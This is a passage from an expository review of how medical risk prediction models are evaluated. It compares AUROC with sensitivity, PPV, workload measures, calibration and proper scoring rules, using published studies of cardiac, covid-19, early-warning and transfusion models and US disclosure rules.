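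When the test set is small, a new model can outperform a published score without strong evidence that it is better. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, complain that researchers compare models on single figures as if these were exact. Askarinejad and colleagues did report intervals and test the differences when they tried nine algorithms on 30 test patients, seven of whom developed atrial fibrillation. The best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.761 for CHA2DS2-VASc, but its interval ran from 0.671 to 0.999 and the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the nine algorithms did worse than CHA2DS2-VASc.

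### Developers usually find that their own model wins

*Comparisons of established risk prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 20 articles that compared at least two of eight well-known cardiovascular scores in general populations. Of the 56 pairwise comparisons in these articles, 50 involved a version of the Framingham score.

Five articles introduced a new model, and in all 12 of their comparisons the new model had a higher AUROC than Framingham. Only one new model's AUROC was more than 5% higher in relative terms (for example, above 0.735 against 0.70). In three later articles with a developer among the authors, the developer's model again performed better. Authors never favoured a competitor over a model they had helped to develop.

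Real progress could explain part of this, since newer models should be better. Independent researchers provide a useful check, and the older model had the higher AUROC in two of their seven articles on the same comparisons. But these numbers are small. If those two results had been distributed at random among all 15 articles, both would have been in the independent group about one time in five.

The evidence about the choice of outcome is firmer. In 32 comparisons that Siontis and colleagues examined, researchers tested both models on an outcome that only one had been developed to predict, and that model had the higher AUROC in 25. Siontis and colleagues call the disadvantaged model a "strawman comparator" and liken the practice to testing a drug against an ineffective treatment. Developers may do this unintentionally, because it is natural to test a model on the outcome they built it for.

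Differences between the established scores were mostly small. Only 10 of the 56 comparisons showed a relative difference in AUROC of more than 5%, and those 10 did not consistently favour the same score. Twenty comparisons had confidence intervals, and only two had a p-value for the difference.

A later review in another field, *Performance of the J-CTO score versus other risk scores*, found a similar pattern among scores that predict how difficult it will be to reopen a coronary artery after a long-standing complete blockage. Nearly all the rivals to the J-CTO score had an AUROC more than 5% higher than J-CTO's in the studies that introduced them. In 33 independent comparisons, the rival did better in eight and J-CTO in 13. One rival, CT-RECTOR, was clearly ahead of J-CTO in four of six independent comparisons and clearly behind in none. A better result in the developers' own study can therefore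 be real, but it is poor evidence that the new model is better until someone else repeats it.

### Harder baselines

Critics of the usual comparison have proposed several stricter baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation for a new model's lead.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| The best score for that particular condition | The gain is not due to a badly chosen competitor |
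| A regression on the same data and variables | The gain comes from the algorithm |
| The best single predictor | Combining several variables is worth the trouble |
| The clinician's own estimate | The model adds something clinicians don't already know |
| Current practice, in a trial | Patients do better when clinicians have the model |

Duan and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the nine variables in their machine-learning model, and it had an AUROC of 0.855 in the internal test. So about 0.17 of the machine-learning model's 0.24 lead over the Caprini score came from new variables and local training data. The more flexible algorithm added about 0.07, and even that figure is uncertain because the test set had only 41 clots.

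### Machine learning against regression

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) pooled this kind of comparison across medicine. It covered 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that had developed both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model. The typical study was small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight events for each variable considered. The machine-learning methods were mostly decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks.

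Fifty-eight of the studies gave usable AUROCs, which made 282 comparisons. Christodoulou and colleagues then asked five questions about each one:

- Was the validation unclear or biased, for example because the researchers had tuned the model on the test patients?
- Did they select variables from the data for only one of the two methods?
- Did they treat continuous variables such as age differently?
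- Did the two methods start from different variables?
- Did they correct for rare events in only one of them?

A comparison counted as low risk of bias only if the answer to all five questions was a clear no. In the 145 low-risk comparisons, the average difference in AUROC between machine learning and regression was zero. In the other 137, machine learning's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, which Christodoulou and colleagues used because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. If the regression had an AUROC of 0.75, a difference of 0.34 on that scale would give machine learning an AUROC of about 0.81.

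The estimated difference of zero has an interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If the regression had an AUROC of 0.75, machine learning's could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78, so the result rules out a large average advantage in those studies but not a small one. The regressions were not especially strong, since only seven of the 71 studies looked for curved relationships between a variable and the outcome. However, datasets with eight events per variable favour simple methods, because flexible ones need more data to avoid overfitting. The review also excluded images, signals and other data with very large numbers of variables, where machine learning has the clearest advantage.

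Later studies with far more patients have found a small gain. In *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between 2012 and 2019, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. They trained their models on the earlier 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. All the models used the 18 variables in EuroSCORE II, so none had extra information. The best model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.834, against about 0.818 for EuroSCORE II. Neither machine learning nor a retrained logistic regression had significantly better calibration than EuroSCORE II.

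Magouliotis and colleagues expect gains of this size for models that use the usual preoperative variables. Regression already captures most of the relationship between those variables and death, so a more flexible algorithm can improve predictions only slightly. Giving a model more information can produce a gain of about the same size. *A machine learning algorithm-based risk prediction score for in-hospital/30-day mortality* presents an XGBoost model with an AUROC of 0.846. Its developers chose its 23 variables from 61 in a very similar set of UK patients.

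Magouliotis and colleagues tabulated six studies, chosen to show the variety of the field and not as a complete sample. New models tended to beat established scores by the widest margins in small studies from one hospital. In one study of 5,443 patients, machine learning reached an AUROC of 0.87 while the established scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.74, but the new model also used information from the operation itself. In another study, of one-year mortality after bypass surgery, logistic regression had the highest AUROC. Only two of the six studies reported calibration, and only one tested its model at other hospitals. The newest methods, such as foundation models pretrained on very large datasets, hardly appear yet in published risk models for adult heart surgery, so these results are limited evidence about them.

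### Twenty-two covid-19 models against age and oxygen level

Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, compared prognostic models with a simple baseline, a single measurement. They collected models that predicted death or deterioration in covid-19 patients and had appeared by early May 2020. Seventeen were specific to covid-19 and five were older general scores such as NEWS2. They rebuilt each model from its published description and applied it to 411 adults admitted to a London hospital, of whom 180 deteriorated and 115 died.

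The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. Oxygen saturation on arrival alone had an AUROC of 0.76 for deterioration in hospital, and age alone had 0.76 for death in hospital. Gupta and colleagues also found that no model had consistently higher net benefit than the single measurement across the range of thresholds. They had first recalibrated every model and single predictor to the London patients, so the models' original poor calibration cannot explain this result. Without recalibration, most of the covid-19 models that gave probabilities would have looked worse, because their predictions were typically far too extreme; one had a calibration slope of 0.18.

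The study covered one hospital in the first wave, and Gupta and colleagues picked the two best of five single predictors using the same patients as in the comparison, which slightly favours the predictors. Some models also needed blood tests that more than half the patients had not had. The 4C Mortality Score, which drew on a much larger group of patients, came out later that year, so the study does not rule out that a covid-19 model could beat age. It does show that the first models had gained little from adding variables, which comparing them only with each other would not have revealed.

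### Early warning scores: one AI model well ahead, two behind

An early warning score flags hospital patients who may soon need intensive care. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 admissions at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2 are points scores that a nurse can work out by hand. The other three are commercial AI models: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the most common hospital record system in the US. The event to be predicted was a move from an ordinary ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours. The PPVs below are at thresholds chosen to give each score about the same sensitivity as a NEWS score of 5, roughly 50%.

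| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% (sensitivity only 44%) |

NEWS, which is free and simple, did better than the more complex Epic index on both measures. A developer who compared a new model only with the Epic index would have had an easier target than NEWS. The order may differ elsewhere, because the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier studies at other hospitals.

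eCART had a large lead, but Edelson and Churpek helped to develop the model, and Edelson is affiliated with the company that sells it. The Siontis findings are a reason for caution. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, later tested the same version on 1.77 million past admissions at 21 hospitals outside the systems where it was trained. eCART's AUROC was 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS. The gap was almost as wide when the software ran live on another 205,946 admissions (0.828 against 0.767). This is much stronger evidence than most new models have, but no independent team has yet repeated the comparison in these data.

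The comparison does not show why eCART performs better. An earlier version that used logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.775, barely above NEWS. But the new version uses 97 variables, including trends such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, and Churpek and colleagues did not compare it with a regression on all 97. The improvement could therefore come from the variables, the algorithm or both. A hospital buying the software may not care which, but a researcher who wants to know whether hospitals need complex algorithms would care a great deal.

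### What clinicians already know

Edelson and colleagues say it is unknown whether any of the six scores finds deterioration that clinicians have not already noticed. Comparing the scores with the study's baselines could not show this, because no one recorded what the doctors and nurses thought.

Churpek and colleagues mention that doctors tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only when a patient is actively getting worse. A model that uses these results can therefore achieve a high AUROC by picking up the doctor's suspicion, while giving the doctor no new information. NEWS is less affected because staff take every patient's vital signs, though they may take them more often from patients who worry them.

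Displaying a score can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, the alert counts as a correct prediction. If it leads to early treatment that prevents the move, it counts as a false alarm. Staff at Yale could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards, so the display could have made the two commercial scores look better or worse. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which suggests the effect was not large.

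Comparing clinicians who use the model with clinicians who don't avoids this problem, but few researchers have done it well. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, cite a systematic review that found only one trial in which researchers had randomised individual patients to an early warning score. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Their own study examined the Epic index in use at Stanford. Edelson and colleagues report that, in this study, patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold appeared less likely to need an escalation of care than those whose scores did not. If that is right, a model that ranks patients worse than a free points score can still help when staff act on it. Accuracy and usefulness are related, but comparing AUROCs cannot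 show whether patients benefit.

### How large a gain justifies replacing a known score

No difference in AUROC is large enough in itself, and Siontis and colleagues chose their 5% threshold only for description. A gain is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of patients.

If the predicted risks of heart surgery patients who die and those who survive each follow a bell curve with the same spread on some scale, then at a specificity of 90%, an AUROC of 0.818 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 50%, and 0.834 to about 54%. In 1,000 operations with 28 deaths, the new model would flag about one more of the patients who die, with the same 97 or so false alarms. The UK did roughly 31,000 of these operations a year in Sinha and colleagues' data, so the new model would flag about 30 more of these patients a year nationally. Flagging them would not save them all, since some have no better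 option than the operation.

Edelson and colleagues counted how many admissions each early warning score flagged and how many deteriorations it caught. At the lower of two thresholds, eCART flagged 73,761 admissions and NEWS flagged 115,301. eCART caught only 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations, and staff would have had 36% fewer flagged patients to check, a difference that could justify new software.

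Whether to adopt a new model also depends on how much work the change takes. Magouliotis and colleagues point out that surgeons won't use a model if they have to type in many variables by hand, and that any fixed formula needs recalibrating as patients and treatments change. A simple score still works when the computer system is down, and a nurse can see which vital sign raised the total, but AUROC measures neither advantage. A gain of 0.016 is probably too small to justify a difficult replacement, though it might be enough if the hospital's software already collects every variable and the new model can directly replace the old one.

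### The hospital's question, and a design that answers both sides

Defenders of the usual comparison reasonably reply that a hospital chooses between the score it uses and the new model. If its surgeons use EuroSCORE II for aortic dissection, a model that beats it for those patients is an improvement for them, and the old score's weakness is a reason to replace it. The hospital cannot use a regression that the developers fitted for comparison and never published.

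The reply holds for the hospital's decision only if the new model is the best option available. The hospital could also use GERAADA, a recalibrated version of the old score or, for covid-19 patients, age alone. A hospital that replaced the Epic index with a new AI model might have done as well with NEWS, which is free. The reply also doesn't support the broader claim, common in papers, that machine learning is better than older methods. The right comparison for that claim is with regression on the same data.

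One study can answer both questions if its designers plan for both from the start. The rules for a fair comparison still apply: new hospitals, independent investigators if possible, an outcome and time horizon that suit every model, the same recalibration for all of them, and paired differences with intervals. The designers would also need to:

1. Test the best specialised score and the best single predictor alongside the score in use.
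2. Include a regression that the developers trained on the same data and variables as the new model.
3. Ask clinicians to write down their own estimate before they see any score, then check whether the model improves on it.
4. Decide in advance what gain would justify switching, in patients caught and false alarms avoided.

Collecting the clinicians' estimates takes the most work, because busy staff have to record a probability for every patient, but a few hundred patients may be enough if enough of them have the event. The other steps mainly require data and access to the formulas.

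A trial is still needed to show whether patients benefit. Siontis and colleagues suggest randomising patients to be managed with information from different models, but concede that such trials are difficult and expensive. For an alert, randomising whole wards may be more practical, since the same nurses look after everyone on a ward and cannot easily ignore what they have learned from the alert. The control group should keep its existing score and routines. It makes sense to reserve trials for models that have already beaten the harder baselines, because a model that adds nothing to age or to a nurse's judgement is unlikely to change what happens to patients.

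## The case for measures clinicians already use

A ward manager choosing an early warning score needs to know how many patients the nurses will have to check, and how many will deteriorate without an alert. An AUROC gives neither figure. In the Yale comparison by Edelson and colleagues, NEWS at a threshold of 5 points had a sensitivity of about 50% and a PPV of 9.5%. The manager can tell from these figures that staff would be alerted to about half of the deteriorations, and that about one alert in ten would be correct.

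Researchers publish validation studies to help others decide whether to use a model, but results can't help people who can't interpret them. Such readers may even draw the wrong conclusion, for instance by taking an AUROC of 0.83 to mean that the model diagnoses 83% of patients correctly. Doctors already judge laboratory tests and scans by sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, so they have no new terms to learn when researchers report a model the same way, though they may still misinterpret the familiar ones.

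Sensitivity and PPV also describe a model as a hospital would run it, at one threshold. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no clinician would choose. A ward that keeps lists of alerts and emergency transfers can calculate both sensitivity and PPV itself, by hand.

### What clinicians asked for in interviews

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. All the clinicians worked in specialist hospitals and had come across AI tools in their jobs.

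The clinicians said they were familiar with performance measures, but found that the AUROC lacked context. One said that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 is not useful if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what the measures meant each time, but said, "I can't immediately say whether it's good or not". Participants wanted sensitivity and specificity at thresholds tied to treatment decisions, and suggested translating them into false positives and false negatives. Some of the AI experts agreed that developers pursue a high AUROC and may overlook whether the model is useful.

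The clinicians also wanted to know when a prediction was good enough to act on. Sensitivity and specificity don't answer that, because a sensitivity of 90% may be high enough for one decision and too low for another. The participants did not agree on how to present performance or what level was acceptable.

The study is small, and Mingels and colleagues recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn, so the volunteers were probably more interested in AI than most doctors. They also fixed the number of interviews in advance rather than continuing until no new themes emerged. The interviews are decent evidence that some clinicians find an AUROC on its own unhelpful, but they cannot show how common that view is or whether clinicians would make better decisions with the measures they asked for.

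### Measuring the workload

Sensitivity describes the benefit of an alert, and three related measures describe what it costs in staff time:

- The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one who has the event. It is 1 divided by the PPV. At the thresholds in the Yale comparison, it was about six for eCART and between ten and eleven for NEWS.
- The flag rate is the share of all patients whom the model flags. For ADNEX in Van Calster and colleagues' data it was 578 of 894, or 65%.
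- Alerts per day is the number of alerts that staff must answer, often stated per 100 patients.

All three follow from sensitivity, prevalence and PPV. Sensitivity multiplied by prevalence gives the true positives as a share of all patients, and dividing by the PPV turns this into everyone flagged:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence / PPV.

Suppose 2% of ward patients deteriorate on a given day, and a score flags 85% of them with a PPV of 11%. The score then flags 0.85 × 0.02 / 0.11, or about 15%, of all patients, so nurses looking after 100 patients will answer 15 or 16 alerts a day.

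An acceptable NNE depends on what staff have to do for each flagged patient. An NNE of ten may be reasonable if a nurse only has to spend a few minutes at the bedside, but few surgeons would accept it for a major operation. The NNE itself also depends on how researchers count. If a patient's score crosses the threshold six times before the patient goes to intensive care, researchers could record one true positive or six, which changes the PPV and therefore the NNE. Researchers who report a PPV should therefore state whether they counted patients, days or single alerts.

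### The argument against the AUROC for early warning scores

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) make the most direct case against the AUROC in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*. They accept it for most diagnostic tests, because the makers of a laboratory test can't know which patients doctors will use it on, so it is reasonable to judge the test by measures that leave out prevalence. But hospitals use an early warning score on every ward patient, and they know roughly how common the event is. Romero-Brufau and colleagues estimate about 0.02 events per patient per day.

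When events are this rare, a small loss of specificity produces many false alarms. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two hypothetical scores that both have a sensitivity of 99%, one with a specificity of 99% and the other with 96%. At a prevalence of 2%, the PPV is about 67% for the first and 34% for the second. They also describe a real case from about 20 years earlier, in which an 18-year-old blood donor repeatedly tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 1 in 5,000 women like her had the virus. One of the researchers calculated that her chance of being infected was about 4%.

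Their main example compares two invented early warning scores, Red and Blue, on a ward with 100 patients.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| PPV | 11% | 30% |
| NNE | 9 | 3 |
| Alerts per day per 100 patients | 16 | 6 |

A hospital that went by the AUROC would choose Red. At 2% a day, two of the 100 patients deteriorate daily, and on average Red catches 1.7 of them and Blue catches 1.4. Red finds one extra deteriorating patient about every three days but produces ten more alerts a day, so staff make more than 30 extra checks for each extra patient found. (Blue's figures work out to nearer five alerts a day than six, which would make the comparison slightly worse for Red.) Romero-Brufau and colleagues think too many alerts cause staff to stop responding, while too few leave them out of practice. They recommend reporting sensitivity together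 with the PPV, the NNE or the alert rate, at every threshold a hospital might use.

The example compares Red and Blue at one threshold each, and staff could reduce Red's alerts by raising its threshold. If Red had a higher specificity than Blue at every level of sensitivity, it would also have a higher PPV at every level, and choosing the score with the higher AUROC would have been right. That choice can be wrong only if the two ROC curves cross, so that each score is better over part of the range.

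In the Yale comparison, NEWS and the Rothman Index had almost the same AUROC. At about the same sensitivity, however, the Rothman Index had an NNE between 14 and 15, about four higher than NEWS's.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that the AUROC is misleading when events are rare. In their view, it measures discrimination and should not be expected to reflect workload or harm. But they do not treat any AUROC as proof that a model is useful, so they and the AUROC's critics both oppose choosing a score by its AUROC alone. They disagree mainly about what to report with it.

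For rare events, some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. The AUPRC takes account of prevalence, but Van Calster and colleagues object that it has no clear interpretation and leaves out the true negatives. The ward manager also couldn't use it to work out how many alerts to expect.

### Why PPV has to be local

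A hospital that wants to use the PPV can't simply copy it from a published study. The formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients who are true positives divided by the share flagged, which includes both true and false positives. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 64.3%. In a clinic where 10% of tumours are malignant, true positives would make up 0.954 × 0.10, or 9.5% of women, and false positives 0.357 × 0.90, or 32.1%. The PPV would be 9.5 / 41.6, or about 23%.

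The table shows what the same sensitivity and specificity would produce among 1,000 women at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False alarms | PPV | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 463 | 22 | 183 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 28% | 267 | 13 | 257 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 321 | 23% | 4.4 |

A surgeon at a cancer centre could tell a woman flagged by the formula that she probably has cancer, but a doctor using the same formula and threshold at a clinic with 10% prevalence would have to tell a flagged woman that she probably doesn't.

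Even this calculation is approximate, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. At the 7.5% prevalence among the ROCkeTS women with an ADNEX result, it gives a PPV of 18%, compared with the 22% that Sundar and colleagues found. That is much closer than the published 72%, but a hospital with enough patients of its own should count how many of its positive results are correct.

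### A transfusion model with an AUROC of 0.90

Surgical teams order blood in advance when they expect to need it, and blood they don't use can go to waste. In *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion*, Eyth, Borngaesser and colleagues (2025) present a score called TRANSFUSE that predicts which patients will need red blood cells during surgery. It adds up points for 24 items known before the operation, such as anaemia and the type of surgery, to a maximum of 62. They developed it at a medical centre in the Bronx and validated it at another in Boston on 542,964 patients, of whom 13,163 (2.4%) had a transfusion.

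In Boston, the score had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.73 for TRUST, an older published score. Its results on the measures clinicians already use were less impressive. With 30 points or more counted as high risk, the PPV was 16.5%, so about five in six high-risk patients did not need blood. Sensitivity was 60.0%, so about 5,300 of the 13,163 patients who had a transfusion scored below 30.

The NPV was 98.9%, but because transfusion is rare, it would be 97.6% if the hospital flagged nobody. An unflagged patient's risk of needing blood was 1.1%, compared with 2.4% for the average patient, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than the NPV alone might lead a reader to expect. TRANSFUSE's accuracy (about 92%) was also lower than the 97.6% from flagging nobody. The PPV is the more favourable comparison, since a flagged patient was about seven times as likely to need blood as the average patient.

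Sensitivity also shows a change between the two hospitals that the AUROC almost hides.

| | Bronx (development) | Boston (external validation) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 86.8% | 60.0% |
| Specificity | 82.3% | 92.5% |
| PPV | 8.9% | 16.5% |
| NNE | 11 | 6 |

At the same cut-off, the score missed 13% of transfusions in the Bronx and 40% in Boston. Prevalence was similar (2.0% and 2.4%), so it explains little of the rise in PPV. Boston patients seem to have scored fewer points. Among patients who had a transfusion, 45% in the Bronx had moderate anaemia, against 0.8% in Boston. This gap is so wide that the two hospitals probably recorded blood tests differently. A Boston surgeon who relied on the published sensitivity of 87% would have no blood ready when a patient needed it far more often than expected.

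Eyth and colleagues chose the cut-off of 30 because it gave the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object to this method because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. A blood bank could instead decide how many units it is willing to prepare for each one it uses, and pick the cut-off with that NNE.

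Setting a minimum sensitivity is no safer, though it comes naturally to clinicians. Van Calster and colleagues point out that requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers can lead to very different thresholds, depending on specificity and prevalence. At a hospital like the one in Boston, requiring 87% sensitivity would mean lowering the cut-off and flagging many more patients.

PPV and NPV also vary within a hospital. Eyth and colleagues report them for separate operations:

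| Operation | Patients who had a transfusion | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel or rectal resection | 7.0% | 15.6% | 95.7% |
| Coronary artery bypass | 12.9% | 29.6% | 93.8% |
| Heart valve replacement | 16.3% | 44.7% | 90.7% |
| Aortic aneurysm repair | 36.2% | 60.0% | 69.7% |

Almost a third of the unflagged aneurysm patients needed blood. The exact share is uncertain because there were only 149 aneurysm repairs, but a surgeon who applied the overall NPV of 98.9% to these patients would greatly underestimate their risk of needing blood. For a model used across many kinds of surgery, the "local population" may have to be defined as patients having a particular operation.

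### Labels, model cards and explainer sheets

Clinicians seldom have time to read a validation paper, so developers and hospitals have tried shorter documents. Google introduced the model card, a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance, written mainly for other developers. Sendak and colleagues adapted the card for clinicians as the Model Facts label, which is based partly on drug fact boxes that summarise a medicine's benefits and risks. The label includes advice on when not to use the model.

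Mingels and colleagues filled in both formats and the TRIPOD+AI checklist for the same prediction model and showed them to their 16 participants. The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but found none of the three sufficient. They saw the three in a fixed order, which may have influenced their answers. Model Facts left out the number of patients, the inclusion criteria and the class balance, which is the prevalence in the training data. Clinicians wanted this information to judge whether the model suited the patient in front of them. They also need the prevalence to judge whether a PPV on the label applies to their own clinic.

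Some hospitals produce their own guides to these measures. The University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* sorts predictions into true and false positives and negatives, then defines sensitivity, specificity, PPV, flag rate and AUROC. The sheet is plainly worded, but it describes PPV as a guide to how far clinicians can trust a positive prediction without mentioning that PPV changes with prevalence. A reader could learn the definition and still apply the 72% PPV from a cancer centre to a general clinic.

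### The US disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to supply some of this information. Certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, must give users 31 "source attributes", including who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, how its developers validated it and how well it performs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to a law firm's summary, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

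The requirement was still in force in early December 2026 but will end on December 28 under HTI-5, a rule ONC issued in October. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC cut 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed, but kept the removal of the model cards.

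According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the change, one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

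A familiar measure such as PPV can inform clinicians only if they see it. Participants in the Dutch interviews said colleagues would not have time to read about a model, and wanted the information inside the software they already used. For example, a hospital in Boston could display next to each TRANSFUSE warning that about one in six flagged patients needs blood.

Most public comments on the proposal opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. The argument for reporting only familiar measures is weaker for these teams, because they have more time than a doctor on a night shift and can ask a statistician about a measure they don't know. But they still need the flag rate and the NNE to decide how many staff will answer the alerts. From December 28, a hospital that wants developers' performance figures will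 have to ask for them, ideally in the purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. It will still have to count its own alerts to find its PPV.

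## The case for measures that reward correct probabilities

A model with wrong probabilities can have higher accuracy, specificity and PPV than one with correct probabilities, so researchers who choose between models on these familiar measures can choose the worse one. Van Calster and colleagues focus on this problem in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, their review for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. The final version came out in December 2025.

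They applied two tests to each of 32 measures. The first is whether the measure is proper, which means that no wrong set of probabilities has a better expected score than the correct ones. The second is whether it has a single purpose, describing either how good the predictions are or how good the resulting decisions are. A measure of decisions has to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

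| Type of measure | Examples | Number | Passed both tests | Reason the others failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUROC, AUPRC | 3 | 1 | Two mix the purposes |
| Calibration | O:E ratio, calibration slope | 6 | 6 | |
| Overall error | Brier score | 9 | 7 | Two are not proper |
| Classification at a threshold | Sensitivity, PPV, accuracy, F1 | 11 | 0 | None is proper, and F1 also mixes the purposes |
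| Clinical utility | Net benefit | 3 | 3 | |

In total, 17 measures passed both tests, 14 passed one, and the F1 score passed neither.

### How accuracy can be higher for the wrong model

Suppose 100 women each have a 20% risk of cancer, and surgeons choose advanced surgery when the predicted risk is at least 10%. A correct model gives every woman a probability of 20% and flags all of them. It is right about the 20 who have cancer and wrong about the other 80, so its accuracy is 20%. A second model wrongly gives every woman 5% and flags nobody, so it misses every cancer but has an accuracy of 80%.

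A surgeon who uses a 10% threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, so a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. On that scale, the correct model's 80 unnecessary operations total 80 and the wrong model's 20 missed cancers total 180. Accuracy ranks the wrong model higher because it counts every error equally.

The Brier score ranks the correct model above the wrong one. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for patients with the event and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. For the correct model, the squared difference is 0.64 for each woman with cancer and 0.04 for each woman without, and the average is 0.16. For the wrong model, the average is about 0.18.

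This is true for any risk, not just 20%. If a patient's true risk is p and the model predicts q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second is zero only when the prediction equals the true risk, so any wrong probability makes the expected score worse. In a small sample, a wrong model can still score better than a correct one by chance.

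Measures fall into three groups on this test:

- **Strictly proper:** only the correct probabilities have the best expected score. The Brier score is one example, and another is log loss, which penalises a confident wrong prediction especially heavily.
- **Semi-proper:** no wrong probabilities beat the correct ones, but some tie with them. The AUROC is semi-proper because it depends only on the ranking. Net benefit is too, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each patient falls.
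- **Improper:** some wrong probabilities beat the correct ones.

Accuracy becomes semi-proper at a threshold of 50%, where a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, becomes semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. Few clinical thresholds meet either condition.

Van Calster and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated patients, whose true risks they knew because they had set them. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with a prevalence of about 30%, and used a threshold of 10%. They compared the true probabilities with ten altered versions. In one version, they divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed every higher one close to 100%.

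| | True probabilities | Altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 74% |
| AUROC | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.096 |

The altered model had higher accuracy because it flagged only patients whose true risk was at least 50%, the cut-off at which accuracy is highest. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.21 a model would get by giving every patient the average risk. Each of the seven summary classification measures in the review, including F1, was better for at least one altered version than for the true probabilities. Passing the first test means only that wrong probabilities cannot improve a measure. A measure that passes may still fail to detect them, as the AUROC did in the table, where it was identical for the two models.

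### What recalibration did to ADNEX

Van Calster and colleagues used logistic recalibration to correct ADNEX's probabilities, which were too low for the 894 women in their example, then recalculated every measure.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 9.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
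| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 79% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy at 10% | 80% | 70% |
| F1 at 10% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity at 10% | 64% | 42% |
| PPV at 10% | 72% | 61% |
| NPV at 10% | 94% | 96% |

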